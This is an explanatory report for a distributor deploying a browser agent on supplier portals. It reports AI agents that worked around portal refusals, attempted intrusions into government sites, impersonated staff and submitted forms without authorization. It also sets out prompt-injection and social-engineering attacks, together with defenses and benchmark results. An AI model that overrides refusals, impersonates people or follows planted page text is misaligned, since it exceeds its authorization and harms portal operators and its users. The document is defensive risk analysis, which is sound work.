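AWM's results also show that multiplying an average success rate by itself can underestimate how often an agent succeeds repeatedly. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, a 20% chance of at least one success in three attempts would mean a 7.2% chance per attempt and about a 0.04% chance of three successes. The actual rate of three successes was 5%, more than 100 times as high. Some tasks must have been easy enough for AWM to complete repeatedly, while it almost never completed most of the others.

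The distributor's average could hide a similar difference between portals. An average of 98% across 12 portals could mean that each works on 98% of days, or that 11 always work and the twelfth works on only 76% of days. In the second case, the distributor can trust most of its data and should focus on fixing collection from the twelfth portal, or go back to having a clerk read it.

Failures also cluster in time. An agent that succeeds on 98% of 250 working days fails on five. If a redesign causes all five failures in one week, about 90% of the 20-day periods in that year contain no failure, compared with the 67% expected if failures were independent. But the distributor has a week of bad data or missed submissions. Retrying would not help, because the agent would meet the same redesigned page. If failures were independent, retrying a read task once would cut the failure rate from 2% to 0.04%.

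A successful trial period is therefore weak evidence that an agent is reliable. Even if the days are independent, 20 successful days in a row show with 95% confidence only that the agent fails on fewer than about 14% of days. That limit doesn't apply once the portal changes.

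## When a portal refuses the agent

Sometimes the agent fails because the portal has blocked it, as the operator intended. The agent can then stop and report the refusal, try again, or look for another way to reach the data. The last option is the most dangerous because it can turn routine data collection into unauthorized access to another company's computer.

### Five kinds of refusal

| Refusal | What appears | Likely cause | Suitable response |
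|---|---|---|---|
| Permission error | "You do not have access", often with error code 403 | The account lacks a right, or the operator has withdrawn it | Stop and tell the employee who manages the account |
| Rate limit | "Too many requests", often with error code 429 | The agent has sent requests faster than the operator allows | Wait as long as the portal asks, then continue more slowly |
| Robot check | A picture puzzle or a box marked "I am not a robot" | Something about the browser looks automated | Hand over to an employee, who asks the operator whether it accepts agents |
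| Locked account | The login fails even with the right password | Too many failed logins, or a suspected theft | Make no more login attempts and call the operator |
| Ban on automation | A clause in the terms, a notice on the page or a letter | The operator does not want agents | Stop until the operator agrees |

The agent can easily miss a ban on automation. The terms are usually behind a link that it has no reason to open, and a letter announcing a ban goes to the distributor's office. An employee therefore has to read the terms of all 12 portals before the agent starts, and again when the terms change.

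A portal may deny access without indicating that it has done so. It may show an empty order list to an account that has lost its rights, or report that a page doesn't exist when the account isn't allowed to see it. The agent would then record that there were no orders that day, and the comparison with purchase orders would reliably reveal the mistake only on the manufacturers' portals.

Some workarounds are acceptable. If the "Export" button fails, the agent can read the same order lines from the screen, because the operator has made them available to that account. But if the portal denies the account access to a price list and the agent signs in with a manager's password to get it, the agent has overridden the operator's decision. A language model can easily confuse the two cases because both keep it from finishing its task. Shayegani and colleagues measured the tendency of models to pursue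 a task whether or not doing so is sensible. A model with this tendency will treat a permission error as one more problem to solve.

### How retries lock accounts and overload portals

Reloading a page often helps after a temporary fault, as Kara and colleagues found with network errors. But reloading after a portal refuses the agent can do damage, even if the agent tries nothing else.

Suppose a clerk changes the password for one portal on Monday evening and forgets to update the agent's copy. On Tuesday morning the agent fails to log in three times, and a scheduling program restarts the job 15 minutes later. If the portal locks an account after five failed attempts in a row, the second run locks it. If the clerk uses the same account, the clerk can't log in either, and orders wait until the portal operator's support desk unlocks it. On a platform like Coupa, the distributor could lose access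 to all its customers there at once.

The program that controls the agent should therefore treat "wrong password" as final. A second attempt makes sense only if a six-digit code expired while the agent was entering it. The program also has to count attempts across restarts, because a limit of three per run didn't prevent the lockout in the example.

Retries can also overload a portal that is already struggling. If a portal stops responding for ten minutes and 200 customers of one vendor each have an agent that retries once a second, the portal receives 200 × 600 = 120,000 requests. If each agent instead starts with a one-second wait and doubles it after every failure, it makes ten attempts, and the total is 2,000. Adding a random delay to each wait keeps the agents from all retrying in the same second.

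Retries multiply when several programs make them independently. If the browser tool, the agent and the scheduler each make up to three attempts, one failed page can cause 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. Only one of the three should handle retries.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis without authorization and caused heavy traffic, including "hundreds of thousands of data queries" to one service (quoted in Willison, 2026).

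### The Australian Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an AI agent got around a series of refusals. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) recounts what the Australian government and OpenAI have disclosed. During an internal OpenAI evaluation, the agent was looking up statistics about Australia on a website that publishes aggregate figures, such as spending, about Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

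On 18 June, the portal repeatedly refused the agent's requests for data. The agent found a workaround and reached files that were not public. It also wrote files to an internal server, according to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The agency was still investigating this in late September.

The harm appears to have been small. The portal is separate from the systems that handle claims and patients' records. Investigators had found no sign that the agent reached personal information or other parts of the agency's network. The files were not particularly sensitive, and the government has since published the data. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called it a very serious incident with a relatively minor impact.

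The delay caused much of the anger. OpenAI found the activity in August, during a wider review of what its models had done in training and evaluation. It first told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, in an email to a public mailbox. Services Australia saw the email the next day, checked that it was genuine and reported the incident to the national cyber security centre on 15 September. The government announced it on 24 September. OpenAI explained the delay by saying it had first checked what its models had accessed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken far too long and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had accepted that it had not done well enough.

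The portal went offline and its data moved to other government sites. Albanese set up a taskforce to review how the government responds to such incidents and whether the law needs to change. The government also sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the case to the federal police. According to a report from the Australian parliament that Willison quotes, OpenAI's chief strategy officer said in early October that the company had added monitoring and that its staff could now intervene immediately and stop training if a model used the internet in ways it shouldn't.

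OpenAI has far more staff to review its agents than an electrical distributor does, and it still didn't find out until August what had happened in June. But the distributor's task is easier because its agent uses only 12 portals. A program can search each morning's log for cases where a portal refused a request and the agent later reported that it had the data. An employee should then find out how the agent got the data. If the agent accessed something it shouldn't have, the distributor should call the security contact at the portal's operator the same day.

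### Attempted intrusions during ordinary searches

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, found other agents that tried to break into websites when they couldn't get data normally. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined the public records of a web security service that agents had used to reach other websites. They found three attempted intrusions in May and June, against the University of New Mexico's digital library, the public data site Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, whose website is separate from the Medicare portal.

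The agents were all looking for ordinary facts and figures, and tried to break in only after other methods had failed. None of the attempts appears to have succeeded, but the public records are incomplete, so Cable and colleagues could not rule out a successful break-in. They link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute, but not on the library, to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own, because the targets, methods and timing match.

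The records also show how an agent can move from a refusal to an intrusion step by step. On 6 March, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics began with a direct request and tried more elaborate workarounds as each attempt failed. By May and June, agents were also attacking the websites. Cable and colleagues think the agents may have learned this during training, though their evidence doesn't prove it. The explanation is plausible because if developers reward an agent for correct answers without penalizing how it got them, training will reinforce any workaround that produces one.

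A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents had made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June, an average of more than two a second. The requests included one crude, unsuccessful attempt to break in. The department said it had seen no effect on its services.

The agents seem to have been working on a question from DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark of difficult web searches. It asks which of four US states had the most school counselors relative to the number of students who reported racial harassment. Answering it requires eight figures, two from each state. Cable and colleagues don't know how many agents took part, but even thousands would not have needed 200,000 requests if each had known where to look.

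More than 10,000 of these requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests OpenAI but doesn't prove it, since anyone can add a tag. The evidence of OpenAI's involvement is weaker for a failed attack on Library and Archives Canada, where agents looking for old divorce records sent 899 requests, 13 of them hostile. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute these requests to OpenAI, although the tactics resemble those of its agents. They also found less aggressive probing of many other US government websites, and some of this probing violated explicit usage policies. No agent in these records obtained information that wasn't already public.

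Other companies' models have behaved similarly. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a volunteer's post of 14 October reporting that MiniMax, GLM and Grok models tried to get past the US Environmental Protection Agency's registration and robot checks while working on public benchmarks. The volunteer could not establish that any of them succeeded. The distributor's agent could meet both kinds of check on a portal.

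*AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by the research organization Epoch AI, reports three events in October 2026, during an alignment evaluation (a test of whether models behave as their developers intend) that involved the company Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch AI's site for weaknesses and impersonated staff, but they did not reach any private data. Impersonation could do more harm in a supplier portal, where an agent might write to the support desk in a clerk's name and ask for the access it lacks. The support desk might well agree, because the message would come from a real customer's account.

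Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, in which its model Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Claude also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Willison quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website. The department did not process them. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

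According to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after these findings. A company whose agents read live portals can't do that, but it can limit the agents' browsers to the addresses of its 12 portals and their login pages. Many of the agents Transluce studied reached their targets through unrelated public websites. Such a limit would have stopped them, but it would not stop an agent from misusing the portal itself.

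### Estimating the risk for a supplier portal

These incidents show that agents sometimes respond to a refusal with an intrusion, even on a harmless task, but not how often a commercial agent would do so in a supplier portal. Most of the websites were public sources of statistics or records, where the agents had no account. The agents were mostly in training or evaluation, and some were probably graded only on their answers. The researchers were looking for bad behavior, so nobody knows how many agents met a refusal and stopped.

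Anthropic's report is somewhat closer to business use because it covers work that Anthropic staff did with Claude as well as evaluations. But it doesn't include how many refusals Claude accepted.

Rates from cybersecurity tests are even less useful for the distributor. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran agents on hacking exercises 122 times in July and found that an agent had gone beyond the limits of the test in ten of those runs (8%). Most of the 19 actions that broke the limits came from one long episode with a single agent. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking and given them a task that called for hacking.

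Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search, covering roughly 481 million records of its models' work, that found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In all four, Claude was taking part in a hacking exercise without the safeguards of the released product. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

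The two rates differ by a factor of millions, mainly because they describe different kinds of work. AISI's agents had strong reasons to attack something, while most of Anthropic's records probably contained no opportunity to do so. Anthropic was also searching for cases at least as severe as those it already knew about, so it would not have counted an agent that opened a price list against a customer's wishes.

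Anthropic's newer models seem to be better at staying within their limits. The company replayed one of the four incidents in a simulation with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It found that both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, the model in the original incident, but still at "concerning rates". They took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, so the result may overstate how often they would cause harm in a real system. Mythos 5 did unusually badly on separate tests of recklessness and willingness to probe boundaries, so the worst incidents may not be typical of other models.

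Anthropic based its claim that Claude Opus 5.5 is less likely to exceed its limits on tests that included impossible tasks. These resemble a portal's refusal because the right response is to report that the job can't be done. Anthropic ran its agent safety tests of Opus 5.5 without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so the model may do better in production. These tests don't measure how often the distributor's agent would accept a refusal.

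The number of refusals matters as much as how the model responds to them. If each of the 12 portals refuses the agent once a month, there are 144 refusals a year. If the agent works around 1% of them, there are about 1.4 incidents a year. Both rates are assumptions. The distributor can reduce the number of refusals by collecting data slowly, keeping its passwords up to date and asking for the right permissions in advance.

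The agent's vendor could estimate the second by building a copy of a portal that refuses the agent in various ways and counting how often the agent stops properly. If it did so in all 300 independent trials, the distributor could be 95% confident that it works around fewer than 1% of such refusals. But a model that recognizes a simulation may behave differently in it, as Anthropic's replay shows. The test copy should therefore look as much like the real portal as possible, and the daily log check should continue after the test.

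### Whose permission counts

The distributor has given its agent permission to use its accounts, but whether that is enough also depends on the portal operator. US courts have addressed this question mostly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, which prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that exceeds authorization. Other countries have their own laws, so these cases are only a guide for distributors outside the US.

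In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the defendant ran a website that brought together a person's accounts at several social networks. With its users' permission, it accessed their Facebook accounts and sent promotional messages to their friends. Facebook sent the company a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address. Power Ventures switched to other addresses and continued.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled that the users' consent might have been enough at first, but not after Facebook's letter. The court compared the company to someone who has a friend's key and permission to fetch jewelry from the friend's safe deposit box. If the bank has barred that person from the building, the friend's permission isn't enough. The court also said that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the Act.

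Under this ruling, a refusal can change the legal position of an agent that was acting lawfully the day before. A person who receives a letter or runs into a block usually understands that the situation has changed. An unattended agent may get past the block and carry on, as Power Ventures did, and its owner may learn of this only later.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police officer had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was entitled to use for work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the Act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse information they are entitled to obtain.

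An agent that copies orders its account can open goes through an open gate, even if the operator dislikes what the distributor does with the data. An agent that reaches a file after a permission error has probably gone through a closed gate. The Court did not decide whether a contract can close a gate or only a technical restriction can, so the ruling does not settle cases where the only barrier is a clause against automation.

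Firms that scrape websites often cite *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*. hiQ collected data from LinkedIn profiles that anyone could see without logging in, and LinkedIn told it to stop. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary order in hiQ's favor because access to public pages probably isn't "without authorization" under the Act. This helps the distributor very little, since its orders and prices are behind a login. A company that doesn't violate the Act can also still be liable for breach of contract. Later in 2022, the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

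*Amazon v. Perplexity* is closest to the distributor's situation, because it concerns an AI agent in a customer's account. Perplexity's browser, Comet, can shop on Amazon for a logged-in user. Amazon sued in November 2025, claiming that Perplexity had ignored its requests to stop, disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and bypassed a technical block. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a user should have the same rights as the user.

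In March 2026, a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's, which is essentially the distinction the court drew in *Power Ventures*. The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction later that month. A preliminary injunction is based on which side will probably win, so it doesn't decide the case.

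Power Ventures and Perplexity were outside companies using their customers' accounts. A distributor that runs its own agent on its own computers is the account holder, so a portal operator would have to object to how it accesses the portal rather than to who it is. If a vendor runs the agent in a cloud browser, the vendor is in much the same position as Power Ventures and Perplexity.

The distributor may also ask the wrong company for permission. A purchasing manager at one of its customers may be happy for the agent to confirm orders, but if a third firm operates the portal, the manager may have no power to waive that firm's terms. The distributor then needs consent from both the customer and the portal operator.

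### The operator's terms and the user's case

Clauses against automation are often broad. Amazon sells supplies to businesses as well as consumers, and its Conditions of Use exclude "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools" from the license it gives its customers. Read literally, the exclusion covers a program that copies the status of the distributor's own orders once a day.

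Amazon takes a different approach with the merchants who sell through its site. In early 2026, it added a policy to their agreement that requires AI agents to identify themselves as automated and stop when Amazon asks. The merchants' portal is more like a buyer-run supplier portal than Amazon's shop is, and a distributor could reasonably offer the same conditions to any portal operator.

Operators have good reasons to want control over agents. They pay for the traffic and deal with the consequences when an agent orders the wrong goods. A login at 06:00 from an unfamiliar data center, followed by rapid requests for every order, looks much the same whether it comes from an agent or a thief. An operator that tolerates undisclosed agents will find it harder to notice stolen accounts, and it can't ask a customer to slow down an agent it doesn't know about.

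Users have a strong case for automation too. The orders and prices concern their own business, and the operator already lets their employees read them. An agent that opens 50 order lines each morning may cause no more traffic than a clerk. A supplier often can't switch portals, because its customer requires it to use that one. A ban on automation then forces the supplier to pay someone to copy data by hand. The ban may also protect the operator's income, since some operators charge for the connections that would make scraping unnecessary.

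The users' case is strongest for slow, read-only collection of their own records. It is weaker for write actions, because a wrongly confirmed order also affects the other company. It does not justify an agent hiding what it is or continuing after a refusal. Even if the operator's reason is commercial, the account holder can dispute the refusal, take its business elsewhere or go to court. An agent that gets around the block makes that decision for the distributor without asking.

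The distributor should write to the portal operators before it starts using the agent. The letter can state which account the agent will use, when it will run, the most requests it will make per minute and what actions it may take. It can also give the phone number of someone who can switch the agent off. An operator that agrees can exempt the account from its bot checks, which removes one of the most common reasons for a refusal. If an operator says no, the distributor should have a clerk use that portal unless it can negotiate another way to get the data.

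## Malicious instructions in portal content

An agent can go wrong even when a portal grants all its requests, because customers and manufacturers write text on the portal's pages as well as the operator. Their text can contain an indirect prompt injection, an instruction that the agent follows instead of its user's.

### Where outsiders can write

The distributor's agent needs eight short fields from each order line, but the pages around those fields contain much more text.

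| Text in the portal | Who can write it | Why the agent might read it |
|---|---|---|
| Order notes and messages | The trading partner's staff | They appear beside the order lines and may announce a new delivery date |
| Product names and descriptions | The manufacturer, or a customer with its own part names | They are in the same row as the part number |
| Company and contact names | Whoever registered or edited the account | They appear at the top of the order |
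| Attached documents and their file names | The trading partner, or another firm whose document it forwards | The agent may look there for a missing price |

Even a company name can carry an attack, since a field that accepts 100 characters has room for a short instruction.

The agent may also read text that a clerk would never see. White text on a white background is invisible on screen but normally remains in the page structure. Text inside a picture can reach an agent that works from screenshots. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in both written comments and images.

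### From an order note to a click

Suppose a customer adds a note to an order asking the reader to open the portal's help page before continuing. Opening the page is harmless, but the distributor never asked for it.

1. The portal stores the note with the order, as it would any other note.
2. The agent opens the order, and the program that drives the browser turns the page into text. The note is now one line among the prices and buttons.
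3. The program sends this text to the model together with the distributor's task. It may mark where the page begins, but no mechanism in the model forces it to treat everything after that mark as mere information.
4. The model may take the note for part of the procedure and reply with an instruction to click element 57, the "Help" link.
5. The browser clicks the link, and the portal receives an ordinary request from the distributor's account.

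The detour adds a few seconds. If the note had pointed to the "Accept order" button, the agent would have taken the same steps with a different element number. The note can also affect what the agent does on later pages if the agent keeps it in its record of earlier steps.

A filter can't delete every sentence that tells the reader to do something, because many genuine notes include instructions that the distributor wants to know about, such as "Ship together with order 4417" or "please confirm by Friday." An attacker can write malicious instructions in the same style.

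### Why a login doesn't make the content trustworthy

Text behind a login can be malicious, because logging in identifies the reader of a page without establishing who wrote the text or whether that person is honest. A criminal may have taken over a customer's account, or a dishonest employee may be using it. The writer may also have no account. For example, if a customer runs a web shop and its software copies buyers' comments into the orders it sends to the distributor, a stranger can add text to the portal by filling in a form on the shop's website.

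In cross-site scripting, an attacker posts a comment containing program code, and the browsers of later visitors run it. Many websites now remove such code from whatever users submit. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) calls the equivalent attack on agents "cross-site prompting" and explains that removing code doesn't stop it, because the attack consists of ordinary sentences.

### Planted comments and false steps

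Shapira and colleagues built a travel website called City-Explorer where visitors could leave comments. They posted malicious instructions there and gave four agents, including OpenAI's Operator and Browser Use, ordinary tasks such as summarizing the page.

The comments were written to look like help with the agents' task rather than instructions to ignore it. For example, one looked like a system note saying that the page was out of date and giving the address of a newer version, which sent Operator to a BBC page. Another got Operator to summarize New York City instead of the cities on the website. Across nine types of attack, success rates ranged from 80% to 100%.

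Operator normally asks the user before it submits anything. But when the user said they were going for coffee and asked it to handle the job "end-to-end", it posted an embarrassing comment under the user's name without asking. Shapira and colleagues found it much harder to get this result without the phrase "end-to-end". An agent that works through 12 portals before the office opens has in effect also been told to handle the job end-to-end.

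An attacker can also deceive an agent without giving it anything that looks like a command. For example, a page might claim that only one step remains and then ask for a bank card number. In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of social engineering, which they call AgentBait. They gave five open-source agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o, 500 tasks on imitation web pages such as shops, surveys and job applications. On average, the agents did what the attacker wanted in 67.5% of the tasks.

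Urgent warnings worked in 62.6% of the tasks that used them. An extra step that seemed to belong to the task worked more often (76.0%), as did a request that seemed to come from a trusted sender (75.8%). In a smaller experiment with a course registration form, an extra request with no explanation succeeded 55.0% of the time. This rose to 78.4% when the page said the step was needed to register for the course the user wanted, and fell to 48.4% when it named a different course.

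This is a particular risk for supplier portals because extra steps are normal there. An agent that uploads an invoice may have to confirm a tax number or choose a reason for a late delivery, so a malicious request to "confirm your bank details to release payment" would look like an ordinary step.

General warnings in the agents' own instructions did little. The SeeAct framework includes an instruction to stop if an action is harmful, but attacks still succeeded in 65.6% of its tasks. Specific limits from the user helped more. Attacks succeeded about 54% of the time when the task ruled out the attacker's goal, compared with about 74% when the goal seemed compatible with the task. The distributor should therefore write "never enter bank details" rather than "be careful", but it can't rely on the model to follow that instruction.

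Wu and colleagues also tried the attacks on 104 test pages made from copies of real websites. The success rate was 12.4% lower there, mainly because the agents had trouble using the more complicated pages. Before the agent acts, their defense, Supervisor, checks whether the page agrees with known facts and whether the action falls within the task. It reduced attack success by up to 78.1% and added 7.7% to the running time.

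Both studies used models that are now old, so their success rates are a poor guide to current agents. The methods are still relevant because an attack that resembles normal work is harder to detect than a request for a password.

### The web entanglement problem

One defense would be to try to limit the agent to the actions its task requires. An agent that only copies order lines has no reason to accept an order, so a program could block the button that accepts orders. To do this, the program has to know what each button does.

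When an agent works through an API, a command such as `send_email(recipient, subject, body)` shows what it will do and to whom. A browser agent's command may be only `click(412)`, and element 412 could be "next page", "Accept order" or "Delete user". To find out which, the defense has to read the page, which also contains the attacker's text. If the defense uses a language model to read it, the attacker can try to mislead that model too. Villa and Tan call this the web entanglement problem.

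Their system, Prismata, asks a model whether the user's task requires a given button, and shows it as little of the page as possible. For an "Accept order" button, the model sees only the task and the route to the button from the top of the page's tree of elements, which might pass through the order section and a toolbar. The order note is on another branch, so its writer can't influence the answer.

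Sometimes outsiders' text is on the route itself, for example when a button is inside a customer's message. Prismata therefore also works down the tree one level at a time and determines who wrote each part before revealing its contents. A heading such as "Customer notes" can mark everything below it as written by users. Text further down can't raise its own level of trust, a rule that Villa and Tan took from a 1977 security model by Kenneth Biba.

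The two judgments produce separate permissions for each element *e*, and Prismata applies the stricter one:

permission(*e*) = min(permission from the route, permission from the authorship check).

A third model, which receives only the task, determines which authors' text the agent needs. An ordinary program then removes the other text, makes the rest read-only and rejects any click that an element's permission doesn't allow. This program doesn't use a language model, so the agent can't persuade it to make an exception.

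An attacker can still interfere if their text is on the route to a button and nothing above it reveals who wrote it. Villa and Tan looked for such cases in 5,664 saved pages, half from popular websites and half from recordings of people doing tasks online. They found 90,408 places with outsiders' text. Only 1,086 of these (1.2%) had something to click or fill in below them, and just 94 (0.10% of the total) also had nothing above them to reveal who wrote the text.

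Ordinary links made up 79 of the 94 cases. Villa and Tan consider these low-risk because opening a link on a well-built website shouldn't change anything. Excluding them leaves 15 cases (0.017%). The distributor should use the higher figure, which counts all 94, because some portals accept an order when someone opens a link. Language models did most of the labelling, and the sample consisted of general websites rather than supplier portals. In a portal, the link that opens an order might well have a customer's project name as its text.

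### Prismata's results and limits

Villa and Tan tested Prismata on WebArena's imitation websites with an agent built on GPT-5.4-mini. They used three kinds of pop-up: an offer of a shortcut, a false notice that the task was complete, and a command for the agent to ignore its instructions. They counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked on or otherwise used the malicious content.

| Average result | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
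|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 85.5% | 0.7% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 29.9% | 26.6% |

Only the shortcut pop-up still worked with Prismata, in 2.1% of cases. In a smaller test with 20 tasks and adaptive attacks, the three pop-ups succeeded in 65% to 100% of cases without Prismata and never succeeded with it.

These are strong results against the attacks Prismata was built to stop, in which the attacker wants something outside the agent's task. Villa and Tan do not claim that it stops attacks within the task. If the agent has to read notes to find new delivery dates, a customer can write a false date. When the task is to confirm one order, the "Accept order" button may also be available on others, so a note could lead the agent to confirm the wrong one. Prismata also works only with text, so it does not protect against instructions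 in images.

The extra checks are affordable but slow. In a comparison on 20 tasks, model costs rose from $1.11 to $1.62, even though Prismata reused many of its earlier judgments. Model requests took about 2.5 times as long in total. The delay may not matter much for a job that runs before the office opens.

### Fixing the plan before reading

Another approach is to decide what the agent will do before it reads anything an outsider wrote. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the best-known example. In these designs, one model plans the work from the user's request alone. Another model, which can't take actions, reads the untrusted text and returns only the values the plan needs.

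The distributor's plan might be to list the open orders, extract eight fields from each line and save the table. An instruction in an order note could corrupt a value but could not add a step that accepts an order. This is a stronger guarantee than relying on a model to recognize an attack, because it holds even if the attack completely fools the model that reads the note.

Villa and Tan argue that CaMeL's method doesn't transfer directly to websites. The method needs commands whose meaning is known in advance, and `click(412)` has no fixed meaning. A general web agent also can't plan every click on a website it has never seen. They reject having developers map each website by hand because that would not work for the whole web.

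The distributor needs only its 12 portals, so an employee can record once how to reach the order list and open each order. A script can then follow those steps and pass the text of each field to a model that has no access to the browser. This setup handles redesigns less well than an agent would, but it removes an attacker's main opportunity, because hostile text can do the most damage in steps that need judgment, such as finding a way past a new screen.

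### How often attacks succeed on current models

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. With the UK's AI Security Institute, a US government centre and several model developers, it turned successful attacks into a benchmark. The version Anthropic reported in its Claude Opus 5 system card has 28 scenarios, including data theft, deletion and unwanted payments. It uses 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked against several models.

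The benchmark estimates the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts. If the attempts were independent and each had the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵.

| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Predicted within 15, if independent | Measured within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
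| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

The measured rates are lower than predicted because the attempts are not independent. A model may be vulnerable in some scenarios and almost immune in others. After one attack succeeds in a scenario, further successes there don't raise the measured rate, and repeated attempts rarely succeed where the model is almost immune. Suppose attacks on a model succeed 15.5% of the time in a fifth of the scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is then 3.1%, the same as for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is about 18%, close to the measured 20%.

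An attacker who finds the one kind of order note that works can keep using it, so the low average success rate will not protect the distributor.

An attacker can also make repeated attempts in a portal with little effort. An order note normally stays in place until the order closes, so an agent that rereads open orders every morning reads it 15 times in three working weeks. The repetition helps the attacker because the model's replies vary from run to run, but it helps less than 15 different attacks would, because a model that resisted a text yesterday will probably resist it again today.

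The choice of model makes a large difference. The most robust model from another company, Muse Spark, had an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna, the cheaper GPT-5.6 variants. Luna completed most of the tasks in Emelyanov and colleagues' test, so a firm that chose it for price and performance could end up with one of the easier targets. However, the comparison is uneven because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the others ran with whatever safeguards, if any, their makers provide to customers.

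### Anthropic's 129 browser environments

Anthropic's own browser test is closer to the distributor's task. It has 129 web environments, each with an attack that the agent is certain to encounter, either in a screenshot or in the text of the page. The attacker gets ten attempts in each environment, and a program checks whether the attack worked. The agent ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product.

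Anthropic tested each model without safeguards and with "auto mode", which combines an input probe and an action classifier. The probe inspects what the agent has read and flags text that looks like a planted instruction. The classifier then checks what the agent is about to do and blocks it if it looks dangerous.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Environments beaten, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode | Environments beaten, auto mode |
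|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, with thinking | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5, without thinking | 4.30% | 15 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8, with thinking | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8, without thinking | 17.8% | 60 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5, with thinking | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5, without thinking | 1.01% | 7 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
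| Mythos 5, with thinking | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

"Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it replies. Anthropic later said that users can't turn it off in Claude Cowork, so the rows with thinking off deserve less weight.

With thinking enabled, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 31.5% on Opus 4.8 to 3.70% on Opus 5. The safeguards made an even bigger difference, since a smaller share of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 with auto mode than against Opus 5 without it.

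Some risk remains even though no attack succeeded in the 129 environments. If the environments were a random sample of the attacks the distributor will face, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 2.3% of those attacks would succeed within ten attempts. But they are not a random sample, and a determined attacker would look for the attacks that do succeed.

The zero also depends on the product's safeguards, not only on the model. Anthropic includes input probes in every Claude Cowork session and adds the action classifier in auto mode. A distributor that connects Opus 5 to an open-source browser tool does not automatically get auto mode, so the columns without safeguards are a better guide to its risk.

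Like a second model that reviews extracted data, a second layer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. An order note that resembles ordinary business may well get past both, because neither layer has information about which orders the distributor wants to accept. The note would look to the probe like a polite request from a customer, and the click on "Accept order" would look to the classifier like one that clerks make every day.

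### Newer results and a stronger attacker

Anthropic's later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on a larger version of the Gray Swan benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Attackers beat Opus 5 within 15 attempts 4.8% of the time, compared with 2.0% on the smaller version, which shows how much these rates depend on the choice of attacks. The rate for Fable 5.1 was 1.0%. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

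Fable 5.1 was still vulnerable mainly when it operated a graphical screen, the setting closest to portal work. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time in that setting, compared with 0.3% when it wrote code and 0% when it used other tools.

Anthropic also revised its browser test, which now has 110 environments. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attack attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 2.09% against Opus 5. None succeeded with auto mode. However, the attackers developed these attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on the newer ones. The test therefore doesn't show how Fable 5.1 or Opus 5 would do against attacks developed against them.

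A coding test in the same system card gives some idea. The test used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through trial and error. Anthropic ran two versions of Shade on the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. The figures are for Opus 5 with thinking.

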